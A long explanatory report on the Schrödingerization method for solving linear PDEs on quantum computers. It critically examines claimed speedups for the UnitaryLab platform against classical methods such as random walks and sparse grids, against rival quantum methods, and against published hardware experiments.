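In theory p runs over an infinite line, but a register of qubits holds a finite number of points, and the Fourier transform joins the two ends of the range into a loop. A profile that moves past the left end reappears on the right and corrupts the values at positive p. The range must therefore be long enough for the distance the profile travels. The technical companion explains that a smooth starting temperature contains very little of the fastest-decaying modes, so a moderate range is enough. Its example, a sine wave with a decay rate of about 10 followed for one unit of time, uses a range from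 about −11 to 10. A sharp hot spot contains much more of the fast-decaying modes and needs a longer range.

The error also depends on the grid spacing. The starting profile e^(−|p|) has a sharp corner at 0, which takes very high frequencies to reproduce, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the spacing. The two-cell circuit avoided this error because the profile of its decaying mode moved exactly eight grid steps. In general, by Hu and colleagues' estimate and ignoring constant factors, reducing the error to one part in 1,000 takes about 7,000 grid points, or 13 qubits.

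Each additional qubit doubles the highest frequency k. The Hamiltonian kH₁ − H₂ grows with k, so the evolution needs more gates, which is a bigger problem than thirteen extra qubits would be on their own.

Only the right half of the profile has to equal e^(−p), so programmers are free to choose a left half that smooths the corner. If the two halves meet with the same slope, a few hundred points give the same accuracy, which takes 8 qubits instead of 13. *Quantum circuits of elastic wave equations via Schrödingerisation* (Jin and Zhang, 2026) uses an even smoother profile, for which the highest frequency needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. This profile differs slightly from e^(−p) just above 0, which adds a small error.

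*Quantum simulation of Liouville equation in geometrical optics* (2026) notes that the method also extends to qumodes, quantum systems that store a continuous quantity instead of a 0 or 1. A qumode could hold p directly, so p would not need a grid.

### Larger grids

A grid of 128 cells has 127 links between neighbors, but the circuit does not need a separate operation for each. The cells are numbered in binary, and links that change the same bits can share an operation. In a grid of four cells, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the links 00–01 and 10–11 change only the last bit, so a single X rotation of the last qubit, the same one as in the two-cell circuit, handles both. The middle link, 01–10, changes both bits. A controlled-NOT first relabels the cells so that only one bit differs, then a controlled rotation mixes them, and another controlled-NOT restores the labels.

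Eight cells need a third operation for the link 011–100. In general, 2ⁿ cells need n operations, so 128 cells need seven.

The operations affect one another, since heat that has just moved from cell 00 to cell 01 can then move on to cell 10. Applying them one after another therefore only approximates heat flowing across all the links at once. To keep the error small, the circuit uses the Trotter–Suzuki method, repeating the sequence in each of many short slices of time. Hu and colleagues prove that the error is at most proportional to 1/r for r slices. Their bound is also proportional to n − 1, so it is zero for two cells, where there is only one operation.

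Adding dimensions to the heat equation is easy because flow along one axis doesn't interfere with flow along another. Each dimension gets its own qubits. The nine-dimensional grid uses 63 qubits and p uses another 13, for a total of 76. Elastic waves are harder because motion in one direction affects stress in the others, so Jin and Zhang need another splitting step, which adds its own error.

The frequency register requires many more operations on a larger grid. In the two-cell circuit, each frequency qubit controlled one rotation with a large enough angle. That shortcut fails when several operations interfere, because many short slices are then not equivalent to one long one. The circuit must repeat the whole block of operations, once for the lowest frequency qubit, twice for the next, four times for the one after, and so on. A smoother starting profile, which reduces the register from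 13 qubits to 8, therefore cuts the repetitions per slice of time from 12,287 to 383.

### What "all linear equations" covers

At the launch of version 1.0 in Chongqing, Jin said that the platform used quantum computing to solve all the linear PDEs of science and engineering, according to 雍. This is close to correct as a description of which equations the method can rewrite. Jin and colleagues give a general formulation for any linear PDE with a first derivative in time. Equations with a second derivative in time, such as wave equations, take the required form when du/dt is treated as an additional unknown.

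The order of the steps matters for some equations. According to the technical companion, introducing p before dividing space into a grid does not always give a Hamiltonian system when the coefficients vary from place to place. Its example is the Vlasov–Fokker–Planck equation, which describes clouds of charged particles. Creating the grid first solves the problem, because the method works for any matrix A.

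The grid formula also affects whether a simple equation such as advection needs Schrödingerization. Advection moves a quantity without losing any of it, and a formula that uses the neighbors on both sides equally gives a system that is already unitary, so it doesn't need Schrödingerization. But this formula produces false ripples around sharp edges. The common alternative, the upwind scheme, uses only the neighbor on the side the flow comes from. It suppresses the ripples by adding some artificial friction, which makes Schrödingerization necessary. Hu and colleagues chose the upwind scheme for this reason. An agent that solves such an equation for a user also has to choose between the two formulas.

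Being able to rewrite an equation also falls far short of having a circuit for it. Hu and colleagues' circuits are specified down to the individual gates, but they require a regular grid and constant coefficients. For other matrices, the theorems assume that one circuit can look up any entry of A and another can load the starting values. Somebody would have to build both circuits for an engine block with cooling channels and several metals, for example.

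Schrödingerization is quickly being applied to more equations. Jin and Zhang list earlier circuits for the heat and advection equations, Maxwell's equations and the Black–Scholes equation, and add circuits for elastic waves. They built and ran their own circuits with the unitarylab package on a local simulator. *Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Solving Linear Distributed Delay Differential Equations* (2026) extends the method to systems whose rate of change depends on a weighted average of their past states.

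### Sources and boundary conditions

A heater inside the rod adds a source term b, so the equation becomes du/dt = Au + b and no longer has the required form. Storing the source in the state alongside u restores that form. For du/dt = −u + 1, which describes an object warming toward a temperature of 1, the enlarged state is (u, 1) and the enlarged matrix has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The second row keeps the second entry constant, and the first row adds that entry to −u.

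Adding a source in this way always gives H₁ at least one positive eigenvalue. Here the original problem is stable, but H₁ for the enlarged matrix has eigenvalues −1.207 and 0.207. The positive eigenvalue makes part of the profile move right, which carries artificial values from negative p into the positive region. Jin and Zhang state that the answer is therefore valid only for p of at least λT, where λ is the largest positive eigenvalue of H₁.

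At T = 10, the example therefore needs p above 2.07. Starting from u = 0, only about 1.6% of runs give this, and half of those show the stored source instead of u, so only about 0.8% are useful. Doubling the stored source and halving its effect on u leaves the equation the same but raises the useful share to about 4%. A person or an agent who overlooks this when setting up the problem could need five times as many runs.

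Boundary conditions change the matrix A, add a source, or both. Holding the ends of a rod at zero degrees, or insulating them, changes only a few entries of A. Holding them at 20 degrees adds a source, because heat keeps entering from outside. *Quantum Simulation for Partial Differential Equations with Physical Boundary or Interface Conditions* (2023) covers such cases and boundaries between different materials. For elastic waves, Jin and Zhang give circuits for edges that are fixed, have a prescribed force, or absorb incoming waves. Geologists need absorbing edges because real ground continues beyond the grid, and a wave that bounced off the edge would look like a reflection from rock. *Structure-Preserving Quantum Method of Lines for Evolutionary PDEs with Mixed Boundary Conditions* (2026) uses related techniques for problems with different conditions on different edges.

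### Coefficients that change over time

The derivation also works when A changes with time. H₁ and H₂ then change with time too, and each frequency gets a Schrödinger equation with a time-dependent Hamiltonian. In the two-cell example, if the rate of heat exchange is α(t) instead of 1, the integral of α replaces t in the rotation angles and phases, and the rest of the circuit stays the same.

In most problems, the order in which the matrices for different times are applied affects the result, so the circuit has to follow the changes closely, for example by holding A fixed during each short time step and updating it for the next. The technical companion proves its gate counts only for constant A and refers readers to other work on time-dependent Hamiltonians. A time-varying source raises the same issue even when A is constant, because the source is part of the enlarged matrix.

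### Nonlinear equations

All of this assumes that A does not depend on u. The equation is still linear if a metal's conductivity changes through the day on a known schedule. But if the conductivity depends on the metal's own temperature, the equation is nonlinear and Schrödingerization does not apply directly.

One way around this is to track the density of many possible solutions instead of following a single one. For a system du/dt = f(u), this density obeys the Liouville equation, which is linear even when f is not. The technical companion shows how to apply Schrödingerization to this equation. But every unknown in the original problem becomes a dimension of the new one. A nonlinear PDE on a grid of 1,000 points would become a linear equation in 1,000 dimensions. At seven qubits per dimension, it would need 7,000 qubits, not counting any for p.

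The Liouville equation is more practical when there are few unknowns. *Quantum simulation of the Liouville equation in classical mechanics with discontinuous potential* (2026) uses it for particles that meet a sudden jump in potential energy, and the geometrical optics paper uses it for light partly reflected at a surface.

A second approach, in *Hybrid quantum-classical algorithms for complex nonlinear partial differential equations with Ginzburg-Landau potential* (2026), combines quantum and ordinary computing to solve nonlinear equations related to superconductivity. It uses Schrödingerization only for the systems of linear equations, of the form Kx = b, that arise during the calculation. These systems don't involve time, so the method first sets up a process that repeatedly corrects a guess and settles at x, then treats this process as a differential equation.

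These limits affect some of the best-known applications, including weather forecasting, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University expected quantum computing to make more timely. The equations of the atmosphere are nonlinear because the wind transports its own momentum, so a forecast would need one of these indirect routes or a linear approximation that holds only for small disturbances.

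## The claimed speedups and what they assume

At the launch of version 1.0, Shanghai Jiao Tong University claimed that, for the linear equations Schrödingerization can handle, the platform could in theory be more than 6 times faster in three dimensions, more than 25,000 times faster in five, and more than a trillion times faster in nine. A footnote to the announcement gives the grid size as 128 points per dimension.

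The Shanghai Municipal Government called the figures theoretical estimates but restated the largest as "trillions of times", while 雍 described them as theoretically verified. A search found no published calculation. None of the three accounts specifies the classical method used for comparison, the accuracy required, or whether the ratios count operations or seconds. If they count operations, the smallest speedup could be a slowdown in running time. For example, at a microsecond per quantum gate and a nanosecond per classical operation, a quantum circuit with a sixth as many operations would take about 170 times as long.

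### Where the figures probably come from

The claimed speedup grows about 65-fold per added dimension between three and five dimensions, and about 80-fold per added dimension between five and nine. A grid with 65 to 80 points per axis would produce this growth, because each new dimension multiplies an ordinary computer's work by the number of points per axis. The 128 points in the footnote would give faster growth, but the quantum circuit also needs more operations with each dimension, which slows the growth in speedup. Judging from only three rounded speedup figures, the university probably compared its method with an ordinary computer that calculates every point of a full grid.

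The team's own cost analysis points the same way. In *Quantum Circuits for partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation*, Hu and colleagues prove that the heat equation in d dimensions takes at most about

d²T² / (h⁴ε³)

gates, where T is the final time, h the grid spacing and ε the error, multiplied by a factor for failed runs. Their classical comparison is forward Euler, the rule of many small steps that the rod example used. It takes about

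T² / (h^d ε) + T / h^(d+2)

operations. Setting h equal to ε, they expect a quantum advantage for the heat equation only above five dimensions, and for advection only above four. A smoother starting profile in the extra variable p lowers the power of ε in the quantum cost from 3 to nearly 1.

The table divides the classical complexity by the quantum complexity, with h = ε = 1/128 and T = 1. The ratios leave out constant factors, logarithms and failed runs. A ratio below 1 means the quantum method is slower.

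| Dimensions | University's figure | Original profile | Smoothest profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | over 6 | 0.000007 | 0.11 |
| 5 | over 25,000 | 0.04 | 660 |
| 9 | over 1 trillion | 3.3 million | 54 billion |

The original profile's results are far from the university's figures. The smoothest profile's results grow in a similar pattern, but the university's figures are 18 to 54 times higher. Constant factors could explain that gap. If they matter that much, however, a sixfold advantage in three dimensions can't be relied on without seeing the calculation.

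Setting the grid spacing h equal to the target error ε also favors the quantum method. For smooth solutions, the error of the usual grid formula for heat shrinks with the square of the spacing, so a spacing of about √ε is enough. With this coarser grid, the break-even point rises from five dimensions to eight for the original profile and from three to four for the smoothest, both above the three dimensions of engine blocks, antennas and rock formations.

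### Loading, failed runs and readout

The strongest argument for quantum computers is storage, since 63 qubits have 2⁶³ amplitudes, one for each point in the nine-dimensional grid. *High-precision quantum algorithms for partial differential equations* (2020), by Andrew Childs, Jin-Peng Liu and Aaron Ostrander, notes that writing out a solution in d dimensions with n points per axis takes at least n^d steps. But a quantum computer doesn't write out the solution either, so a fair comparison has to give both computers the same input and require the same output.

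Loading an arbitrary list of 2⁶³ starting values would take about 2⁶³ operations, which would cancel the speedup. Hu and colleagues' gate count includes the Fourier transforms, the evolution and the measurements, but not the loading of the starting temperatures. Loading takes far fewer operations if those temperatures have a simple structure, such as a product of nine one-dimensional profiles. The circuit can then load each profile separately, 1,152 numbers in all. But a temperature distribution that starts as such a product remains one as the heat spreads, so an ordinary computer can solve the problem almost instantly as nine separate rods. To benefit from the quantum method, a user needs starting data that a small circuit can load but that doesn't allow a shortcut like this.

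Failed runs can also become much more common as the number of dimensions grows. The chance of success depends on how much the sum of the squared values shrinks. Suppose all the heat in an insulated nine-dimensional box starts in one cell and ends up spread evenly. The sum then shrinks by a factor of 2⁶³, and only one run in 2⁶⁴ succeeds. Amplitude amplification would reduce this to a few billion rounds, still a lot for a circuit that is already long. With a smooth start, ‖u‖ may fall by only 10% for each dimension, in which case about one run in 13 succeeds.

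The user also has to read the results out of the quantum computer. *Quantum PDE Solvers in Practice* (2026), a benchmark on the heat equation, found that reading out the whole solution already took up most of the computational work on a grid of just 128 points. It found no overall quantum advantage at the sizes it tested. It identifies a few summary figures, such as the total energy or the flow of heat through a boundary, as a more realistic target, because the number of different measurements required stays the same as the grid grows.

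In Hu and colleagues' method, the share of successful runs directly gives an estimate of ‖u(T)‖², which they call the energy. Estimating the total heat takes more gates, because it is the sum of the temperatures, whereas measurement probabilities give their squares. One way to do this is to apply a Hadamard gate to every position qubit, which makes the amplitude of the all-zero outcome proportional to the sum.

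Estimating a probability precisely also takes many runs. Repeated measurement needs about 10,000 runs at worst to get within 0.01, and 100 times more for each further decimal place. Amplitude estimation, a quantum routine, needs only about 10 times more work for each place, but its circuits are longer. *Quantum Signal Processing for Linear PDEs* (2026) states that loading data and reading out results are both still difficult on quantum hardware, and that the potential for an end-to-end advantage is not well understood.

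### The length of the circuit

Hu and colleagues' formulas also allow a rough count of the gates in the nine-dimensional case. The count assumes a box with sides of length 1, surfaces held at zero degrees, α equal to 1, and a final time of 0.01. It also assumes 128 points per axis, eight qubits for p over a range from about −10 to 10, and an error of 1% in the evolution. The formulas then give at most 1.7 million controlled-NOT gates per time slice, and the error bound requires about 900 million slices. One run would therefore take about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ of these gates, or 50 years at a million gates per second.

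Proven error bounds for the Trotter–Suzuki method often overestimate the error, so the calculation might need far fewer slices. But even one slice is too long for a machine without error correction. Error correction spreads the state of each reliable qubit over many physical qubits so that the machine can detect and repair faults. If each reliable qubit took 1,000 physical qubits, the 71 qubits in this example would take 71,000, not counting working space. Error correction also slows the machine, because it has to check for faults throughout the calculation.

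### Better methods for ordinary computers

Nobody who had to solve a nine-dimensional problem would use forward Euler on a full grid, so outperforming it is a weak test. *Quantum vs. classical algorithms for solving the heat equation* (Linden, Montanaro and Shao, 2020) makes a stricter comparison between five classical and five quantum algorithms. Each had to estimate the total heat in part of a box to within ε with at least 99% probability, and return the result as an ordinary number. The comparison did not count the computation needed to evaluate the starting temperatures.

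For six of the methods, the table gives the power of 1/ε with which the work grows, ignoring logarithms. For example, a power of 2 means that ten times the precision takes 100 times the work. The last column comes from the methods' general formulas.

| Method | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical time-stepping | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Classical fast Fourier transform | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
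| Classical fast random walk | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Quantum linear equations | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| Quantum Fourier transform with repeated runs | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| Quantum version of the fast random walk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classical Fourier transform is the fastest method in one dimension. In two dimensions, the quantum random walk is equally fast, ignoring logarithmic factors, and in three or more it is the fastest. Its speedup over the best classical method is at most quadratic, meaning that the classical running time is at most the square of the quantum running time. The quantum method based on linear equations is never the fastest.

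The random walk does so well because the heat equation also describes particles that wander at random. In the time-stepping rule for the rod, the fraction r of a point's heat that moves to each neighbor can be read as the probability that a particle steps there. A computer can start many particles in proportion to the initial heat, move them at random and count the fraction that end up in the region of interest. In nine dimensions, the computer stores only nine coordinates per particle and never builds the grid. With 10,000 particles, the typical error is at most half a percentage point, in any number of dimensions. The fast version skips the individual steps and draws each particle's total movement from a known probability distribution.

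Suppose the user wants an accuracy of one part in 1,000 in nine dimensions. Ignoring constants, time-stepping on the full grid takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the fast random walk takes a million. Switching from the grid to the random walk therefore gives a 30-billion-fold speedup on an ordinary computer. The quantum random walk would add another factor of 1,000. Most of the gain in many dimensions comes from abandoning the full grid, which doesn't require a quantum computer.

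The fast walk works only for simple rectangular regions. The ordinary walk handles irregular shapes but needs work proportional to 1/ε³. Linden and colleagues also note that the linear-equations method adapts more easily to other boundary conditions and to questions other than total heat.

Sparse grids are another way to avoid using the full grid. They combine many small grids, each fine in only a few directions and coarse in the rest, and leave out the points needed to represent fine detail in every direction at once. In nine dimensions, a standard sparse grid with a finest spacing of 1/128 has about 243,000 interior points, while the full grid has about 9 × 10¹⁸. The method works well if the solution is smooth enough for the missing detail to be negligible, but poorly if the solution has sharp features that don't line up with the axes.

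Smoothness helps quantum methods as well. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Quantum PDE Solvers via Gevrey Regularity* (2026) gives a circuit for the Poisson equation, which describes, for example, temperatures that have settled under constant heating. The number of gates grows only slightly faster than the number of dimensions, but this bound covers a single attempt and leaves out failed runs. A fair comparison would also need a classical method that exploits the smoothness.

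The ten methods Linden and colleagues compared don't include Schrödingerization, which appeared two years after the comparison was published. Hu and colleagues don't cite the comparison or consider random walks. *Comparative Analysis on Two Quantum Algorithms for Solving the Heat Equation* (2025) applied the same test to two quantum methods, including a newer solver for linear equations. When each had to produce the same ordinary number, both needed work at least proportional to 1/ε in one dimension, and neither beat the classical Fourier transform.

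Linden and colleagues recall an older example of the same problem, a proposal for an exponential quantum speedup in calculating how objects scatter electromagnetic waves. Other researchers later argued that the speedup could be at most polynomial for a fixed number of dimensions.

### How the team has improved the method

The Schrödingerization team has mainly studied how much computation it takes to prepare the solution as a quantum state. *Dilation theorem via Schrödingerisation* (2023) reported that this computation grew as 1/ε³ with the original method and as 1/ε with another way of embedding the problem in a larger unitary operation. For the heat equation, the two methods needed about the same amount of computation, because the alternative also needs more as the grid gets finer.

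*On the Schrödingerization method for linear non-unitary dynamics* (2025) shows how to remove most of this disadvantage by using smoother starting profiles. The number of times the circuit must load the starting data and look up the matrix A then grows as slowly as theory allows.

This improvement answers the criticism that Schrödingerization handles precision badly. It doesn't change how much work it takes to turn the final state into an ordinary number, and it doesn't slow down the random walk.

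### Rival quantum methods

The closest rival is linear combination of Hamiltonian simulation, or LCHS. It uses the same Schrödinger equations, one for each frequency k, and writes the solution as a weighted sum of their evolutions:

u(t) = Σ c(k) e^(−i(kH₁ − H₂)t) u(0)

Unlike Schrödingerization, LCHS never transforms the frequencies back to p, but the methods are so similar that they had the same weakness. The first version of LCHS used weights that match the profile e^(−|p|), so it needed frequencies up to about 1/ε. Later versions switched to weights that match smoother profiles.

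Low and Somma (2025), in *Optimal quantum simulation of linear non-unitary dynamics*, reduced the highest frequency to about log(1/ε) while keeping the sum of the weights bounded. They estimate that their version needs at most a tenth of the computation of the previous best LCHS, and that nobody can improve it by more than about a factor of three. They also analyze Schrödingerization as a variant of LCHS and find that its usual implementation has a strictly worse scaling factor, so it needs more repetitions.

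For the nine-dimensional box, Low and Somma's bounds give a few hundred thousand uses of the circuit that encodes A. Even if each use took 10,000 gates, the calculation would take about an hour at a million gates per second, compared with 50 years for one run of Hu and colleagues' circuit. Part of this gap arises because the bound on the older circuit is pessimistic. The rest comes mostly from how each circuit simulates the Schrödinger equations, and Schrödingerization can use the better simulation methods too. The choice among the five simulation methods in UnitaryLab's library could therefore affect the run time much more than the choice between Schrödingerization and LCHS.

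LCHS is still improving. *Linear Combination of Hamiltonian Simulation with Commutator Scaling* (2026) combines it with multi-product formulas, which add several Trotter–Suzuki circuits so that their errors partly cancel. The computation required then depends on how strongly the parts of the Hamiltonian interfere with one another, which is only weakly in many physical systems. According to *Resource-efficient quantum simulation of transport phenomena via Hamiltonian embedding*, one simple form of LCHS runs many randomly chosen circuits and combines the results on an ordinary computer, while Schrödingerization needs only one circuit.

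Quantum linear-system solvers such as HHL instead write all the time steps as one large system of linear equations and solve it at once. This works for some equations that don't meet the stability condition of LCHS, but the solver has to load the starting data many more times than LCHS does. In Low and Somma's comparison, the number of loads for a recent solver of this kind grows with the size of A multiplied by the time, while for LCHS it depends only on how much the solution shrinks. For the nine-dimensional box, the difference is a factor of several thousand, which matters most when the starting data is hard to load.

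Origin Quantum's method is contour-based matrix decomposition (CBMD). *Quantum Simulation of Non-Hermitian Special Functions and Dynamics via Contour-based Matrix Decomposition* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the residue theorem from complex analysis to turn a function of A into a weighted sum of functions of Hermitian matrices, which a quantum computer can handle more easily. For equations like the heat equation, the method in the paper's November 2026 revision only matches the precision scaling of the best LCHS.

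The larger gains are over a direct method that sums the terms of a Taylor series. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a matrix whose rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1). At t = 3, their formulas give a scaling factor of about 3.3 for CBMD, ignoring a constant, and about 4,600 for the direct method. LCHS also avoids this large factor. CBMD's new contribution is extending the approach to damped waves and to Bessel and Airy functions.

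The publicity went further than the paper. 每日新闻摘录 (2026), in *本源量子最新研究成果被国际量子科技权威期刊QST录用！*, credited the method with a significant advantage in query complexity and suggested that it could speed up calculations of complex turbulence. Turbulence is nonlinear, but the paper's equations are linear. Its bounds for equations like the heat equation also leave out source terms, and its counts exclude the gates that load the starting data. The claims about applications for UnitaryLab's competitors therefore go beyond their theorems in much the same way as the claims for UnitaryLab.

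### Problems that could still gain

Three-dimensional problems may allow a speedup if the user wants only a few numbers. *End-to-End Quantum Algorithm for Differential Equations* (2026) works through the linearized Poisson–Boltzmann equation, which describes the electric field around a large biological molecule in salty water. It covers every stage from ordinary input to ordinary output, including the preparation done on an ordinary computer. The total gate count grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of grid points, and slightly faster than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

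The paper describes this as an exponential improvement over classical methods in the number of grid points, which is correct but easy to misread, because the number of points needed depends on the accuracy. In three dimensions, if the error shrinks with the square of the grid spacing, an accuracy of one part in 1,000 takes about 30,000 points, up to a constant. A good classical solver needs work roughly proportional to that number, and the quantum algorithm needs work proportional to about 1,000. This 30-fold advantage would have to outweigh the overhead of error correction and slower gates. It grows with precision, so very accurate calculations are more promising.

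In many dimensions, the most promising problems for a quantum speedup are those that random sampling handles poorly. Random sampling works for heat because the weights are probabilities, which are never negative. With waves, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, so the sampling error can be much larger than the answer. The standard example is a group of interacting quantum particles, where each particle adds three dimensions. An isolated group already obeys Schrödinger's equation and doesn't need Schrödingerization, but a group that loses energy to its surroundings does need a method of this kind. Such systems are therefore a more natural use for it than heat in a nine-dimensional box.

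Option pricing has many dimensions but is easy to sample. According to *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications and their full resource requirements, classical sampling needs about 1/ε² random paths to reach an accuracy of ε, while a quantum version needs about 1/ε steps. For an option on nine shares and an accuracy of one part in 1,000, classical sampling needs a million paths, which a laptop can usually run in seconds. At one part in a million, it needs a trillion paths against a million quantum steps, and a quantum computer might be faster. Few traders need that much precision, because the volatility estimates used to calculate the price are far less accurate. *Mind the gaps* (2025), an overview of the field, similarly finds that many quantum algorithms have a proven advantage on large error-corrected machines, but that useful applications to real-life problems are hard to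 find.

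## Runs on simulators and quantum machines, and trials with users

Youshu Quantum reports working with three kinds of backend: simulators, quantum computers that run gate circuits, and special-purpose optical machines. A simulator can confirm that a circuit gives the right answer, and a gate machine can show whether it still works despite noise, but the optical machines can't run the circuit.

### What a simulator can confirm

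Each additional qubit doubles the memory a simulator needs to store the complete quantum state. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits need 16 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, slightly more than a gigabyte), which is the entire memory of many laptops. Forty qubits need 16 TiB, 1,024 times as much, which calls for a large cluster.

The founders' published tests were far smaller. In *Quantum Circuits for partial differential equations via Schrödingerisation*, Hu and colleagues ran their heat circuit on a local Qiskit simulator with four qubits for the rod and three, five or seven for the extra variable p. The largest version had 11 qubits, whose state takes up 32 KiB. Tests this small are enough to check a circuit, because the exact temperatures at the rod's 16 points are easy to calculate and compare with the results.

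Engineers at Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software, used Schrödingerization to model a substance that spreads out as a flow carries it along, like smoke in wind. In *Hamiltonian Simulation for Advection-Diffusion Equation with arbitrary transport field*, Gomes, Sharma and Pathak (2025) ran their method on a simulator with up to 30 qubits, in two and three dimensions, with flows whose speed and direction vary from place to place.

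No simulated run, however large, can show a quantum speedup, because the simulator is a program running on an ordinary computer. Simulating the circuit also takes more work than solving the problem directly. The table compares the memory needed to simulate a Schrödingerization circuit with the memory needed to store only the temperatures, using 128 points per dimension and eight qubits for p.

| Dimensions | Qubits | Simulated circuit | Temperatures alone |
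|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 512 KiB | 1 KiB |
| 3 | 29 | 8 GiB | 16 MiB |
| 5 | 43 | 128 TiB | 256 GiB |

The simulator needs 512 times as much memory in every row because it stores a copy of the grid for each of the 256 values of p, and each complex amplitude takes twice the space of a temperature. Every gate updates a large share of those amplitudes. For the three-dimensional problem, where Shanghai Jiao Tong University claimed a speedup of more than six times, a good desktop computer could simulate the circuit, but it would solve the heat equation much faster without simulating the circuit.

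Some simulators save memory by storing the state in compressed form, which works when the qubits are only weakly entangled. They can handle many more qubits, but if one of them solves a problem, that is evidence that the problem doesn't need a quantum computer.

Simulations can still indirectly support a claim about future speed. If researchers build the circuit for larger and larger grids, they can count its gates and measure its error, then estimate how long a quantum machine would take. That estimate depends on the machine's gate speed and error correction, which the simulation doesn't test.

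### UnitarySpark

UnitarySpark, the company's desktop system, mainly runs such simulations locally on graphics chips. According to 投资界, it can be used for debugging algorithms, teaching, research and joint proof-of-concept projects, and lets users start engineering tests without waiting for large error-corrected quantum computers.

A search found no chip model, memory size or benchmark for it. Memory would determine the largest circuit it can simulate in full. A 33-qubit state would fill 128 GiB of memory, so a system that size would have a practical limit of 32 qubits. Graphics chips speed up each gate by updating many amplitudes at once, but they don't reduce the memory the state needs.

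UnitarySpark's budget of around 100,000 yuan is too small to include a superconducting quantum computer, so users who want results from quantum hardware have to send the job elsewhere. In October 2026, QuantumCTek (国盾量子), one of Youshu Quantum's hardware partners, announced plans to supply a complete superconducting quantum computer to China Telecom's quantum subsidiary for about 64.77 million yuan, roughly 650 times UnitarySpark's price, according to 东方财富网's *国盾量子：拟销售1台超导量子计算整机 合同额6477万元* (2026). That amount covers the chip, the control electronics and the refrigerator that the chip needs.

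### The company's hardware tests

Youshu Quantum says it has tested PDE algorithms on a superconducting machine with QuantumCTek and run a fluid-mechanics case on a special-purpose machine. 投资界 adds that the company has strategic partnerships with QuantumCTek, QBoson (玻色量子) and Zhongqi Wuliang (中器无量) and has completed joint testing on real machines. 钛媒体's *全栈式量子科学计算平台企业酉术量子完成天使轮融资* (2026) mentions an engineering test in which a Chinese general-purpose quantum computer "participated".

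That word doesn't specify how much of the calculation the quantum computer did. In many hybrid methods, the quantum computer handles one small step and an ordinary computer does the rest. "Joint testing" is also vague. It could mean solving a differential equation, or it could mean sending a two-qubit circuit to the machine and getting the counts back, which is how engineers would normally check a new connection.

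A search found no paper or partner statement that gives, for any of these tests, the number of qubits, the circuit depth (the number of gate layers that run one after another), the error, or a comparison with the exact answer. Without these numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the machine solved an equation or returned mostly noise. The claims may well be true, since small quantum circuits run on real machines every day and the founders know how to build them.

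*Transient Heat Conduction on Quantum Hardware* (2026) shows how much detail such a report can include. It used a different method, a variational solver, in which an ordinary computer adjusts the settings of a short circuit until its output satisfies a system of linear equations. The paper lists the IBM machine, the software versions and the individual qubits, and the circuits were fixed in advance. The heat problems had 4, 8 and 16 unknowns, and their circuits used 2, 3 and 4 qubits with 2, 6 and 9 two-qubit gates, respectively. According to the paper, differences between the results can't be attributed to problem size alone, because the circuits also differed in layout and structure and ran at different times.

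These problems are small enough to solve with a pocket calculator, but the details let another group repeat the experiment. That isn't possible with the tests Youshu Quantum announced.

### Published experiments with related circuits

Two published experiments come closer to Schrödingerization, but both left out the part that makes it necessary.

The first, in *Resource-efficient quantum simulation of transport phenomena via Hamiltonian embedding*, ran on Aria-1, a computer from the American company IonQ that uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. The team simulated a flow carrying two bell-shaped humps diagonally across a 10-by-10 grid. They gave every position along each axis its own qubit, so the 100 grid points took 20 qubits instead of the 8 that binary numbering would need. This encoding kept the gates simple because each operation involved only pairs of neighboring positions.

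The largest circuit had 212 single-qubit gates and 115 two-qubit gates. Noise limited the team to two time slices. The paper shows the measured distributions beside a noiseless simulation and a high-resolution classical solution. The measured humps moved in the right direction at the right speed, but the distributions were much coarser than the classical solution.

The team used the grid formula that treats both neighbors equally, which makes advection unitary from the start. The circuit therefore had no p register, and the team discarded no runs for having the wrong value of p. For the upwind formula, which does need Schrödingerization, the team only estimated the size of the circuits.

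In the second experiment, Gomes and colleagues ran 40 time steps of their smoke-in-wind problem on an IBM machine, using a grid of 256 by 256 points. The grid needs eight qubits per axis, so it took up all 16 qubits in the experiment and left none for p. They shortened the circuit by dropping the controlled operation that adds the upwind formula's artificial friction.

Their reasons for dropping it are sound for this problem. The friction is weak when the grid is fine and the solution is smooth, and they calculate that the omitted operation differs from doing nothing by about 0.001 per step in two dimensions. Over 40 steps, this could add up to at most about 0.04. However, the omitted operation is also the part of the advection circuit that needs p, so the run did not test the complete method.

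The number of steps is also less impressive than it looks. Gomes and colleagues cut the circuit depth of a single step from about 100,000 to about 500 and rebuilt the state on an ordinary computer at each step, so the machine never had to keep a state intact through all 40 steps. On a larger grid, reading out and reloading the state so often would cancel any speedup, because the number of values to rebuild grows with the grid.

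The complete method could be tested on a small circuit. The earlier circuit for two pieces of metal exchanging heat has seven qubits, including six for p. By a hand count, its two Fourier transforms need 60 two-qubit gates, its controlled rotations need 6, and loading the starting profile needs at most 62. The total, at most 128, is close to the number IonQ's machine ran, although a chip on which only neighboring qubits can interact would need extra gates. If each two-qubit gate failed 0.5% of the time, about half the runs would have no such failure. The result could be checked against the exact answer, which is known.

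### What the gate machines can run

The leading machines can now run much longer circuits than these. *Thermalization Across Scales on a Digital Quantum Processor* (2026) reports experiments on two 120-qubit IBM computers, one of which was also used in the heat-conduction study. The largest circuits had 3,240 two-qubit gates and a two-qubit depth of 72. The researchers ran each setting 40,000 to 120,000 times.

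Errors are common in circuits of that length. At a hypothetical failure rate of 0.3% per two-qubit gate, only about one run in 17,000 would finish without a gate error. The researchers used several techniques to suppress the noise. Their problem, how interacting quantum particles settle into equilibrium, also suits the hardware because the particles correspond directly to qubits. Differential equations on a grid need more gates for each time step. The nine-dimensional heat problem from the speedup calculation would take up to 1.7 million controlled-NOT gates for a single time step, about 500 times as many as IBM's machines ran in total.

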